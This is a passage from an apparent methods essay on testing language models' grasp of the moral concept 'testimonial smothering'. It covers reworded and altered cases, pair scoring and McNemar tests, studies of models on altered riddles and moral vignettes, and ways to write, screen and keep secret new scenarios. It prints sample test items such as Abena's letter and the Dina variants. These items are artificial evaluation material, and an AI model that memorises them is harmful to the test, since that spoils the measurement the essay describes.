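The full description also stated how many people would die in each case, which the model had to remember when given only the name, so the two versions differed in more than wording. A question like "Is the clinic case an example of testimonial smothering?" has the same problem as the name, because the model can answer it only from memory.

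Himmelreich also found that the answers changed over time. GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt was yes 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% nine days later, although OpenAI reported serving the same version of the model. If a tester ran the original cases one week and the reworded ones the next, a change like this could look like an effect of the rewording. Running the original and reworded cases in mixed order in a single session avoids this problem.

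A model may also change its answer after an edit only because its answers vary from run to run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their dilemmas from 2,939 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. But when the models judged an identical text several times, their verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of the posts, depending on the model. The edits themselves may therefore have had almost no effect.

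Retelling the dilemma from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, well above that level. One version, for example, was a third-person story that called the writer "the main person". These versions also dropped the forum's own vocabulary and changed the question to match, so the narration may not account for the whole effect. The format of the task had an even larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied features such as whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, the structured formats agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts.

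These rates can't serve as error rates for a concept test. The dilemmas had no answer key, so some of the changed verdicts may have been improvements, and the changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. The small edits also changed much less of each post than a full rewording would. The rates are mainly useful for showing how much a tester should hold constant while changing the words.

A reworded case is meant to keep the original's meaning, so even a perfect rewording removes only part of what a model may remember. In the murder-mystery experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded mysteries helped a model about as much as training on exact copies.

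If a model does as well on the reworded cases as on the originals, its score probably doesn't depend on the exact wording, but it could still depend on remembering each case's facts and verdict. A lower score on the reworded cases is more informative, provided the rewording kept all the facts, because it means part of the original score depended on the wording.

### Scoring the versions together

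Altered cases are meant to catch models that always repeat the familiar verdict, but ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish these models from ones that guess. If half the items are originals and half are alterations, both score 50%. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed measures for a similar problem in causal reasoning that balance accuracy on factual and counterfactual questions.

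For a concept test, the simplest solution is to score pairs. The model earns a point only if it gets both the original and its altered version right:

| What the model does | Items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the familiar verdict | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Gets each item right 90% of the time, independently | 90% | 81% |

Random guessing gets both versions in a pair right 25% of the time, because each guess has a one-half chance of being right. A pair score well below 25% suggests that the model gives the same answer to both versions.

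The model might give that answer for reasons other than memory. In Himmelreich's study, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini both answered yes 100 times out of 100 when asked whether the user should pull the lever. When he asked whether the user should *not* pull it, o3-mini answered no every time, which was consistent with its first answer, but GPT-4o-mini still answered yes 91 times. If every original case in a concept test is a true example of the concept, a model that always answers yes will give the same answers as one that has memorized the verdicts. The test therefore also needs published cases where the verdict is no and the alteration changes it to yes.

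The reworded case is best kept out of the overall average. It has the same verdict as the original, so in a set of three versions, a model that repeats the familiar verdict would get 67% of the items right. The pattern of answers is more useful. For the clinic story, the most informative patterns are these:

| Original | Reworded | Altered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The model used the deciding fact, or guessed luckily. |
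| Yes | Yes | Yes | It remembers the case, missed the changed fact or says yes to everything. |
| Yes | No | No | It recognizes the original wording and says no to anything less familiar. |
| No | No | No | It doesn't see the case as an example or says no to everything. |

A model that shows the third pattern answers both the original and altered versions correctly, even though it may understand nothing, so the tester should also score the reworded and altered versions as a pair. A model that guesses gets all three versions right one time in eight.

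To find out whether rewording lowered accuracy, the tester needs a *paired test*, which compares the model's results on the two versions of each case instead of the two overall scores. Cases that the model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, show no difference. Let *b* be the number of cases it gets right in the original and wrong in the rewording, and *c* the number that go the other way. Under the exact form of McNemar's test, each of these *b* + *c* cases is equally likely to go either way if rewording makes no difference.

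Suppose a model gets 36 of 40 originals right and 30 of the 40 rewordings. If six cases went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.03. If ten got worse and four got better, the model's scores would still be 36 and 30, but the probability would be about 0.18. The first result is fairly good evidence that the wording mattered, but the second could easily be noise.

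The test also shows that a tester can learn little from a handful of cases. With five published cases, even if the model got every original right and every rewording wrong, the probability would be 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Asking about each story ten times doesn't add cases, but it helps find the model's most common verdict on each version, which can then be used in the test.

### What happens when the deciding fact changes

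*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) kept the form of familiar tasks but changed an assumption behind each one, for example by rotating the directions in spatial problems. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), there were 11 such tasks, and the models tested included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did much worse on the changed versions, though usually better than chance, which suggests that they had some general ability as well as habits tied to the usual version. A separate check showed that GPT-4 usually understood the new assumption, so its errors weren't simply failures to follow the instructions.

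In the same year, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to stories that test whether a reader can work out what a character believes. For instance, a character who can't see inside a container will believe its misleading label, but making the container transparent changes the answer. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models still ignored that containers were transparent.

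Soffer, Sorin and colleagues applied the method to medical ethics in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, July 2025). Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the study was led, describes two of their examples. One alters a well-known puzzle about a boy who is hurt in a car accident with his father. The surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!", and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The altered version states that the boy's father is the surgeon, but some models still answered that it was the mother.

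The other example is closer to a moral concept test. In the familiar dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had already consented, and many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. Mount Sinai's account doesn't include how many models did this or how often, so the examples show that the error can happen in a moral case but not how common it is.

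Schröder and colleagues measured how much moral ratings move when a description is changed, though only for older models. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.42 and Llama-3.1's by 1.18. People thought it was good to campaign for the release of *wrongfully* convicted prisoners (2.60) and bad to do so for *rightfully* convicted ones (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81. Its average rating didn't change sign for any of the 30 descriptions.

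The largest set of results on recent models comes from riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered each riddle ten times, with extended reasoning switched off, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

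| | Originals right | Altered right | Pairs right (calculated range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 35.6% to 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 32.3% to 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 82.0% to 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not comparable |

The other two columns limit what the last can be. A model that misses 2.3% of the original riddles and 65.4% of the altered ones must get both riddles right in 32.3% to 34.6% of the pairs. Claude scores slightly better than Gemini on the original riddles but gets fewer than half as many pairs right.

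Fascendini and colleagues tested the models' memory by giving them the first 40% of each original riddle to complete. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory contributed to both results. Claude and Gemini each reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, but Gemini still solved most of the altered ones, so memory doesn't make the error inevitable.

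The riddles were also hard to alter cleanly. The researchers had planned to accept one answer for each, but they found that some altered riddles still allowed a trick answer. For instance, the cowboy's horse could be called Sunday even if he leaves on Monday, so they counted that answer as correct. People got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong, so these weren't trivial even for readers who probably hadn't memorized the originals. The full set is now online with its answers, so later models may have been trained on the altered versions too.

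Riddles probably produce more of these errors than moral cases would, because the altered riddles describe ordinary events but still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests that something strange has happened. A moral question can mislead in the same way. "Should the doctor override the parents?" suggests that the parents have refused, and "Why is this testimonial smothering?" suggests that it is. "Is this testimonial smothering, yes or no?" doesn't assume either answer.

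### Careless reading and suspected typos

A model may get an altered case wrong without reciting a memorized answer. It may have missed the changed fact, as people do, or treated the change as a mistake, which would sometimes be reasonable. In one of Schröder and colleagues' original items, someone cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and the altered item changes this to "to shave him". The two versions differ by one letter, so a reader could easily suspect a typo.

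Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found several recurring patterns in models' errors on altered puzzles and math problems, including "Input Distrust" and "Partial Instruction Attention". Something like both explanations therefore seems to apply.

The most direct way to test whether a model is reading a surprising word as a typo is to tell it that the text is correct. Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that surprising words were not errors. GPT-4o-mini still rated the shaving almost as badly as the shaming (−3.82 against −3.90), while people's ratings rose from −2.94 to 0.48.

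Yan and colleagues found that without such an assurance, more than 20 models scored about 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Adding a sentence that guaranteed the problems were correct and asked for a literal reading raised scores on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average. OpenAI's o1 rose from 30% to 41%. Suspected typos therefore seem to explain a small part of the gap.

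That estimate is rough. The models date from early 2025 or earlier. Also, 32 of the 158 written problems had no solution, so an assurance that nothing was wrong with them could have discouraged the right answer. The 52-point gap is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose originals that leading models could already solve. The assurance also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, and the researchers found that models given it often became too strict about wording. A tester who uses an assurance should therefore include it with every version of the case.

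Careless reading is harder to isolate as a cause of failure. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave models questions that left out information needed for the answer. Most models that reason at length detected early on that the question might have no answer but rarely stuck to that conclusion, so careless reading can't explain all such failures.

To investigate a wrong answer to the altered clinic story, a tester can ask the model whether the woman told the doctor about the beatings. The tester asks this after the model has given its verdict, because asking earlier would point the model to the deciding fact.

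If the model answers that she kept quiet, it misread the story or replaced the new ending with the familiar one. If it answers that she told him and still calls the case smothering, it has probably misapplied the concept. A model that answers correctly and then withdraws its verdict is harder to interpret, because it may have properly considered the fact only when the question drew attention to it.

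A changed fact is much less likely to be taken for a typo if the story states it twice. The altered clinic story could continue with "He writes down what she says about her husband and asks to see the bruises." A typo would not produce both that sentence and the one before it.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a more general defense of the models, that expecting a trick is sensible if nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that this doesn't change their conclusion, because the models still didn't check whether the given riddle needed a trick.

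That reply is right for anyone who relies on the verdict. If parents have agreed to a transfusion, advice on how to overrule them is useless, whatever led the model to give it. But the defense matters more when the question is whether the model has the concept. A model that replaces the changed ending with the familiar one may still judge the familiar one correctly. Its mistake would then be about what happened, not about what counts as testimonial smothering. The follow-up question helps to distinguish these two kinds of mistake, so the tester should report its results alongside the pair score.

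## Writing new scenarios

A reworded or altered case is still based on a story that may be in the model's training data. A *new scenario* is a case that someone writes for the test without basing it on a published case, so there is no earlier verdict for the model to have memorized. The model may still have memorized the definition, so new scenarios need a definition-only baseline too.

Most tests of models' moral abilities use ready-made cases. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. In 66 of them, the cases stayed fixed, so newer models may have trained on those cases. Artificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem appeared in 37 papers, staged everyday scenes appeared in 24, and cases from real-world sources appeared in only 14.

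Almost all of the papers also used stories or questions that already highlighted the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues counted only one that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find those facts. Someone writing new scenarios therefore has to decide how plainly to present the important facts, as well as where the stories should come from.

### Four sources of material

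| Source | What it offers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the community | Situations that no article covers | People who know the literature may retell its standard cases |
| Real accounts from after the training cutoff | Events that nobody designed to fit the definition | The account may lack a deciding fact |
| Templates filled by a program | Matched versions that differ in one factor | Every story has the same shape |
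| Cases written by a model | Thousands of stories at low cost | The stories may follow ones the model has read |

The people who use the term "testimonial smothering" are often not the people it describes. When a tester asks for an example, academics who know Dotson's article may offer a version of a published case. People who have held back in front of an audience that wouldn't understand may never have heard the term, but they can describe situations that aren't in the literature. The tester can ask them about a time they left something out when talking to someone, and why. Some of the answers will be cases of smothering, and others will be cases of tact, haste or embarrassment, which the tester also needs.

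A contributor describing an experience of smothering may also hold back from the tester if they doubt that the tester will understand. They may tell more to an interviewer from their own community. In anonymous online surveys, contributors may have a chatbot write their stories. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models were used in up to 45% of survey submissions.

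Real accounts are useful if they date from after the model's training cutoff and don't retell an older story. But a record of what someone said rarely shows what they left out, so the tester needs accounts in which people later explain what they had held back, such as interviews, memoirs or testimony to a second inquiry. Using a private person's account also requires permission, and any changes made to disguise them must preserve the facts that determine the correct answer.

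Templates were an early way to produce new dilemmas in bulk. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, started from a diagram of what causes what in a dilemma. GPT-4 filled in the agent, the action, the harm and the benefit, and the researchers joined the pieces into stories. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents will temporarily lose a space they love. In another version they would lose it anyway, because the city has ordered construction. Each of the 50 scenarios came in eight versions, which varied three things:

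- whether the harm was a means to the benefit or a side effect
- whether it would have happened anyway
- whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it

When GPT-4 wrote the means and side-effect versions together, it couldn't reliably keep them distinct, so the researchers had it write them separately under human supervision. A hundred people then rated versions of ten scenarios. The first two factors had weak effects on their ratings in the expected direction, and the third had no clear effect. Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

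A template for testimonial smothering could have a slot for each of Dotson's conditions, and the tester could remove one condition at a time. The slots make a good checklist for writing scenarios. But if a program also writes the sentences, a model may learn to recognize the pattern, as in the murder-mystery experiment on shallow generalization.

Today's models can write much more varied stories. In the 2026 study, Kilov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draw up 52 moral themes from a dictionary of morally charged words. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 short dilemmas around those themes. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to vary the topics and, for example, to avoid a second story set in a grocery store or about a character's grandmother. They then selected 1,000 of the dilemmas.

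Using a model to write scenarios works less well for a rare concept. A model whose training data contains only a few stories of testimonial smothering may write another one like them, and a model under test may have been trained on the same few. The tester can reduce this risk by choosing a writing model that isn't in the test and giving it a list of facts without the concept's name. The 2026 study tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

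### Models and people on published and new stories

The best-known comparison of published and new moral stories combines several of these sources. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five abilities:

1. Identifying the morally relevant features of a situation.
2. Judging how important each feature is.
3. Giving reasons why the features matter.
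4. Combining the reasons into an overall judgement.
5. Recognizing what further information would help.

For each story, models and people named up to five relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and gave a reason for each. They then recommended an action and listed what other information would be useful.

The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. One was the famous dilemma of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Six models answered all 12, and 22 people answered three each. The researchers chose the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and decided which was better on each of the five abilities.

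To turn these choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system *i* a strength *β<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability that a judge prefers system *i* to system *j* is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*β<sub>i</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

On a scale that sets the strength of human answers to 0, GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying features, so judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

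Four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying features. Only GPT-4o did better at giving reasons, and only Llama 3.3 did better at reaching a clear conclusion. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five abilities.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant details, and an expert in moral philosophy picked the best 12. In one, Ethan visits the home of a family that wants to adopt a cat. A train passes, it has rained recently, and Ethan is slim. The family's three young children are thin and wear clothes with holes, and Ethan's boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never uses the word "neglect". The question is what more Ethan should do, if anything.

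This time, three models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The percentages below, calculated from the published scores, are how often a judge would prefer the model's answer to the human one:

| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
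| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at judging how important the features were. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini did better than people at recognizing missing information. Professional philosophers, added for this experiment, did no better than other people on any of the five.

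The reversal is real but modest, since judges would still choose even Claude's answer about two times in five. The judges were members of the public, and they often disagreed. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority on a comparison, whereas about 64% would have if eight or nine judges had flipped coins. The scores measure which answer these readers preferred, which may not be the one that identified the right features.

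### Did novelty or noise cause the reversal?

Kilov and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the difficulty of finding relevant facts among irrelevant ones, though they also mention overlap with training data. Their experiments can't separate these causes, because the second set of stories was new and also had more irrelevant detail and less loaded language.

A new group of 22 people also wrote the human answers, and most of the judges now lived in Britain instead of North America. Every model's score is relative to the chosen human answers, so better human answers would have lowered all the models' scores. That alone wouldn't explain why Claude's score fell so much further than some of the others.

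The situations in the stories were also less novel than the wording. In one, a dying grandmother asks her grandson to have her life support switched off. In another, a woman must decide whether to tell a friend that the friend's boyfriend has been unfaithful. Training data surely includes many discussions of both problems, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain a model's failure to identify what mattered.

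Noise therefore seems the better explanation, but the 2026 study complicates that conclusion. Kilov and colleagues added noise to their 1,000 new cases by putting a short positive, neutral or negative story before the case, putting an unrelated chat before it, or having GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details. Eight models listed the morally relevant features with and without the noise.

The noise significantly changed the number of features that models listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. To compare the content, the researchers matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the similarities, which they measured with embeddings. The averages were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that noise mostly affected how models divided up and presented the features,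 and that the moral content stayed much the same. A model with half a billion parameters scored close to the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

The measure could still miss a small but important failure. Suppose a model lists five features without noise and omits one of them with noise. If the other four each match at 0.88 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.61, the average is still 0.83. In a case of testimonial smothering, the missing feature could be the doctor's ignorance, and omitting it would reverse the verdict. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the number of features might reflect moral changes their measure is too coarse to detect. They also point out that a model giving the same generic answer to every version would look perfectly stable.

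In the 2025 study, the researchers removed loaded language. In 2026 they instead rejected stories with too little moral vocabulary, preferred those with the most, and told GPT-5.4 to keep the existing wording when it added details. A model can find the word "betrayed" in a long paragraph more easily than it can recognize a betrayal that nobody names. The 2026 models were also newer and used a high reasoning setting, and the study didn't compare them with people.

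Irrelevant detail alone therefore seems unlikely to cause large failures in recent models. The loss of loaded language could explain part of the 2025 reversal, but neither study tested it separately. The combinations they did test look like this:

| | Plain telling | Facts buried in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases | First experiment of 2025 | Not tested |
| New scenarios | Original versions of 2026 | Second experiment of 2025, noisy versions of 2026 |

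A tester can fill all four cells by writing a plain and a detailed version of every case, published or new, and using the same loaded words in both versions or none in either. If the model is less accurate on the detailed versions than on the plain versions of the same cases, the detail is responsible. If it is less accurate on plain new cases than on plain published ones, the new cases may be unfamiliar or just harder.

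### Screening the new items

The tester needs people to answer both the old and new items to find out whether the new ones are harder. If people who know the concept also do worse on the new scenarios, memory isn't the only explanation for a model's lower score. The tester can reduce the difference in difficulty by matching the two sets on length, the number of facts that decide the answer, and the number of those facts the reader has to infer. The tester then needs to correct statistically for any remaining difference.

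*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) used this kind of matching to study whether models recall familiar programs when they make machine-recovered code more readable. Asjad wrote 20 new functions and matched them to 25 textbook ones on seven properties, including length and loop depth. The two sets didn't differ significantly on any of the seven. But with so few functions, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected, so this doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard.

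Asjad also warns that, even with matching, an author who knows what he hopes to show might unintentionally write functions whose names are hard to guess. He wrote the new functions himself, and he recommends having someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the items. An easier check, which he didn't run, is to see how well people can guess the names from what the functions do.

People who write moral scenarios can bias a test. Someone who expects models to fail, for example, may write strained cases that confuse everyone. It is safer to give writers the facts a story must contain and tell them only that readers will classify it. Each writer should produce both "yes" and "no" cases; otherwise a model could infer the verdict from the writer's style.

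Before using a new scenario, someone other than its author should screen it:

1. Search the text for the concept's name, phrases from the definition, and words such as "silenced" that suggest the verdict.
2. Compare the plot with the list of published cases, because a writer may reproduce one without realizing it.
3. Have people who know the concept check the verdict, as with altered cases.
4. Ask people who don't know the concept what happened in the story, to catch confusing sentences and missing facts.
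5. Give the whole set to a model under an invented word with no definition, to check that the stories don't reveal the answers.

The tester shouldn't drop items just because the model under test gets them right. The remaining items would make the concept look harder for that model than it is.

### A new scenario of testimonial smothering

This one is a letter:

> Dear Esi,
>
> The bus is late again, so I am writing this at the stop. Our new floor machine has come. It is orange and as loud as a tractor. Mr. Pryce wants a page about my work for the hospital newsletter, which he has edited for eleven years.
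>
> Over tea I told him what two visitors on Ward 6 called Kofi and me because we are African. He laughed and said, "Families, eh? That can go in the funny column." He said the same about Kofi's story last spring and printed it next to a cartoon. By the weekend people on the wards were calling Kofi that name. He complained, and the agency stopped giving him shifts. It is the same agency that pays me.
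>
> I had written a paragraph about Ward 6. There was room for it, and I wanted it in. But Mr. Pryce would have put it beside the crossword and thought he was doing me a favor. So my page is about the machine, how much water it holds and how you steer it. He says it is my best yet.
>
> Save me some plantain.
>
> Abena

The question is "Is this a case of testimonial smothering, yes or no?" The intended answer is yes, but people who know the concept would have to confirm it. These are the main choices behind the letter:

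| Choice | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The speaker tells the story in a letter | A model can't rely on the usual form of a short third-person case |
| The audience edits a newsletter | This departs from the familiar plot in which a woman confides in an official |
| Mr. Pryce is friendly and makes a joke | The reader has to work out that he hasn't understood, without a word like "dismissive" |
| He did the same last spring, and people then repeated the insult | His ignorance is lasting and harmful |
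| Kofi lost his shifts, and the same agency employs Abena | The reader has to infer that speaking is risky for her |
| There was room for the paragraph | Lack of space can't be the reason she left it out |
| The bus, the machine's color and the plantain | A plain version can omit these without changing the verdict |

Like the story of the engineer's new job, the letter needs a second version with the opposite verdict. In that version, Mr. Pryce puts down his cup, asks exactly what the visitors said and offers to print it in Abena's words without her name. Nothing suggests that he misread Kofi's story. Abena still leaves the paragraph out because Kofi has asked her not to retell what happened.

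A reader who has only the definition might solve both letters, so the pair needs a baseline score too.

### Keeping the items secret

Abena's letter is now in print and a model may train on it, so a tester should write a new scenario with the same construction rather than reuse its text. New scenarios can quickly become published cases. Three of the published vignettes in the 2025 experiments came from a 2023 version of the template project by Fränken and colleagues, and the 12 scenarios written for those experiments are now online in the paper's appendix.

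Items can also leak before publication. Testing a closed model means sending every item to the company that runs it. The terms of the account determine whether the company can keep the items or train on them, so the tester should check those terms first. Asking a chatbot to edit a story or pasting the whole text into a search engine also sends the story to a company. A tester can run a downloadable model on a private computer without sending the items to anyone.

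Keeping test items secret makes it harder for others to check the test. Asjad didn't publish his new functions until the paper came out, but he recorded a *hash* of each one before running the study. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Even a small change to the file would produce a different code, so readers can confirm that he didn't alter the functions after seeing the results. A tester can also publish only a few examples and let independent reviewers read the full set in confidence to judge the quality of the items, which a hash can't show.

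It also helps to write more scenarios than the test needs and choose at random which ones to hold back. When the same company releases a new model, the tester can run it on both the used items and the reserve, and run the earlier model on the reserve too. If the new model does much better on the used items and the earlier model did about equally well on both sets, the used items have probably leaked, because random selection makes large differences in difficulty unlikely. Running either model on the reserve sends those items to the company, so each new release needs a new reserve.

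## Testing cases near the concept's boundary

A new scenario can still be too easy if the definition alone decides it. A *boundary case* is one that competent users of a concept find hard to decide, or that differs from a clear case in one condition. The definition often leaves such cases open, so a good answer is stronger evidence that the model grasps the concept.

Boundary cases also appear less often in training data, because authors tend to illustrate a concept with clear examples. Mohamed (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Testimonial Smothering*, points out that in all of Dotson's examples the speaker says nothing relevant to the subject. Those examples don't show whether a speaker who tells half of her story also counts as a case of testimonial smothering.

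Boundary cases have a less reliable answer key because competent users disagree about them more often. If 95% of users say yes to a clear case, two of them picked at random will agree about 90% of the time. If 60% say yes to a boundary case, two of them will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that knew the concept as well as any of these people would therefore seem to be guessing if the tester scored it against one person's verdict.

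### Could an outsider predict the next case?

Philosophers have long argued about how much a description can help someone grasp *thick* moral concepts such as *cruel* and *courageous*, which seem to describe an act and evaluate it at the same time. Non-cognitivists hold, roughly, that evaluating something means expressing an attitude rather than stating a fact. On a simple version of their view, "cruel" has a descriptive part, which picks out certain acts, and a separate element of disapproval.

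John McDowell attacked this view in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes the central passage. McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who makes no attempt to understand why its members admire the acts they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument in steps like these:

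1. If a concept separates into a description that fits exactly the right cases and an attitude toward them, someone could learn which cases it covers without understanding the attitude.
2. Nobody could predict the members' verdicts on new cases without understanding the attitude.
3. So the concept doesn't separate in this way.

Most of the dispute is over the second step. An example from Simon Kirchin, quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, shows why someone might accept it. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who desperately wants it might be cruel. Refusing can be kind if the reason is a risk to her teeth, but sharing might be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and the list of facts that could do so has no obvious end.

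R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, thought the second step was false. He argued that someone who doesn't value kindness could still predict whom others will call kind by noticing who resembles the people they already call kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the resemblance is purely descriptive, which is what McDowell disputes. Bernard Williams took the middle position that an observer can predict a community's verdicts without sharing its values, but has to grasp the point of those values in imagination. Blomberg finds the argument weak overall, partly because it depends on an intuition about the outsider that not everyone shares.

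A language model's training text contains the members' praise and complaints as well as descriptions of what they did, so the model isn't in the outsider's position. Blomberg also cites Jonathan Dancy's argument that connectionist models, networks that learn from examples, make it at least possible to master a concept whose cases share no descriptive feature. McDowell's argument therefore gives no reason to expect models to fail on new cases, but it does give a reason to doubt that a definition is enough, especially for a rare concept. A model that has read three articles about a community's term and almost nothing by the people who use it is much closer to the outsider's position than a model judging cruelty is.

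Philosophers call a concept *shapeless* if no descriptive similarity unites its cases. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be broken into parts has to accept that they are shapeless. Väyrynen objects that the difficulty isn't specific to evaluative concepts. To say what all painful things have in common, you probably need the word "painful", and philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in other terms. New cases may go beyond any independent description of an evaluative concept, but the same is true of many other concepts.

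If Väyrynen is right, a model that does badly on boundary cases of testimonial smothering may also do badly on those of every other concept. A tester can check this by including boundary cases of a familiar concept, such as *promise*, written in the same way. Equally poor results on both would suggest a general weakness with boundary cases.

### Cases that nobody has settled

Some boundary cases may have no right answer yet. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for this possibility. According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if something could turn up for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back from the dead. Nothing people have said about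 cats so far determines whether this creature is a cat.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it more precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 m. No one can define "cat" precisely enough to settle every future case, because no one can foresee all the cases that might raise doubt. He thought that most empirical concepts, though not all, have open texture, as *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) notes.

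Dotson's concept probably also leaves some cases undecided. Suppose a tenant reports a neighbor's racist abuse to an automated complaints line, which twice files her report under "noise". The third time, she mentions only the noise. Dotson's conditions presuppose an audience that can be ignorant, and they don't settle whether software is such an audience.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't satisfactorily distinguish questions about meaning from questions about what people know. Testers face the same difficulty. Five people may disagree about whether a concept applies to a story because the concept doesn't settle the case, or because two of them missed a sentence in the story.

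### Writing the cases and collecting judgments

1. Start from a clear case that people who know the concept all accept, and list the conditions it meets.
2. Write variants that each remove or weaken one condition and keep everything else the same. Weakening can produce a series, such as a listener who has made five ignorant remarks, one, or none.
3. Work out what each published definition implies about each variant. If they all give the same plain answer, treat the variant as an altered case with a clear verdict. Keep the variants on which the definitions are silent or conflict.
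4. Ask several competent users, separately, how well the concept fits, from 0 (certainly not a case) to 100 (certainly a case), and which fact mattered most. Nobody should rate a story they wrote.
5. Let them read each other's reasons and rate the case again. Save both sets of ratings. A person who overlooked a fact will often move, so a disagreement that survives this step is better evidence that the concept leaves the case open.
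6. Give the model the same question and scale in several fresh conversations, and compare its median rating with all of the people's ratings.

### Four variants of one story

Here is a clear case to start from:

> The head teacher asks Dina why her son has missed a week of school. Boys in his class have been following him home and calling him a thief because he is Roma. When Dina mentioned name-calling last term, the head said, "Your families take everything as an insult." He wrote in the boy's file that his mother was hostile to the school, and a social worker came to the house. Dina wants to tell him about the boys. But she is sure he would take it the same way again, so she says her son had a cold.

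The case includes the social worker's visit to show that the head's false belief about Dina has already caused harm. This matters because *risky* has a narrower meaning in Dotson's article than in ordinary English. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* quotes her as saying that risky testimony can lead to false beliefs that cause social, political or material harm.

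The story of the woman with headaches fits this less well because the danger to her comes from her husband's threat, not from a false belief the doctor would have. To make the case clear, a tester could add that the doctor also treats the husband and, thinking the couple just has ordinary rows, might tell him in a friendly way what she had said.

**Silence from fatigue.** Suppose Dina has come straight from a night shift and wants to go to bed, so she says her son had a cold. Dotson defines smothering as cutting one's testimony *in order to* keep it within what the audience can handle. Dina has no such purpose, so this isn't smothering, and the story belongs with the altered cases.

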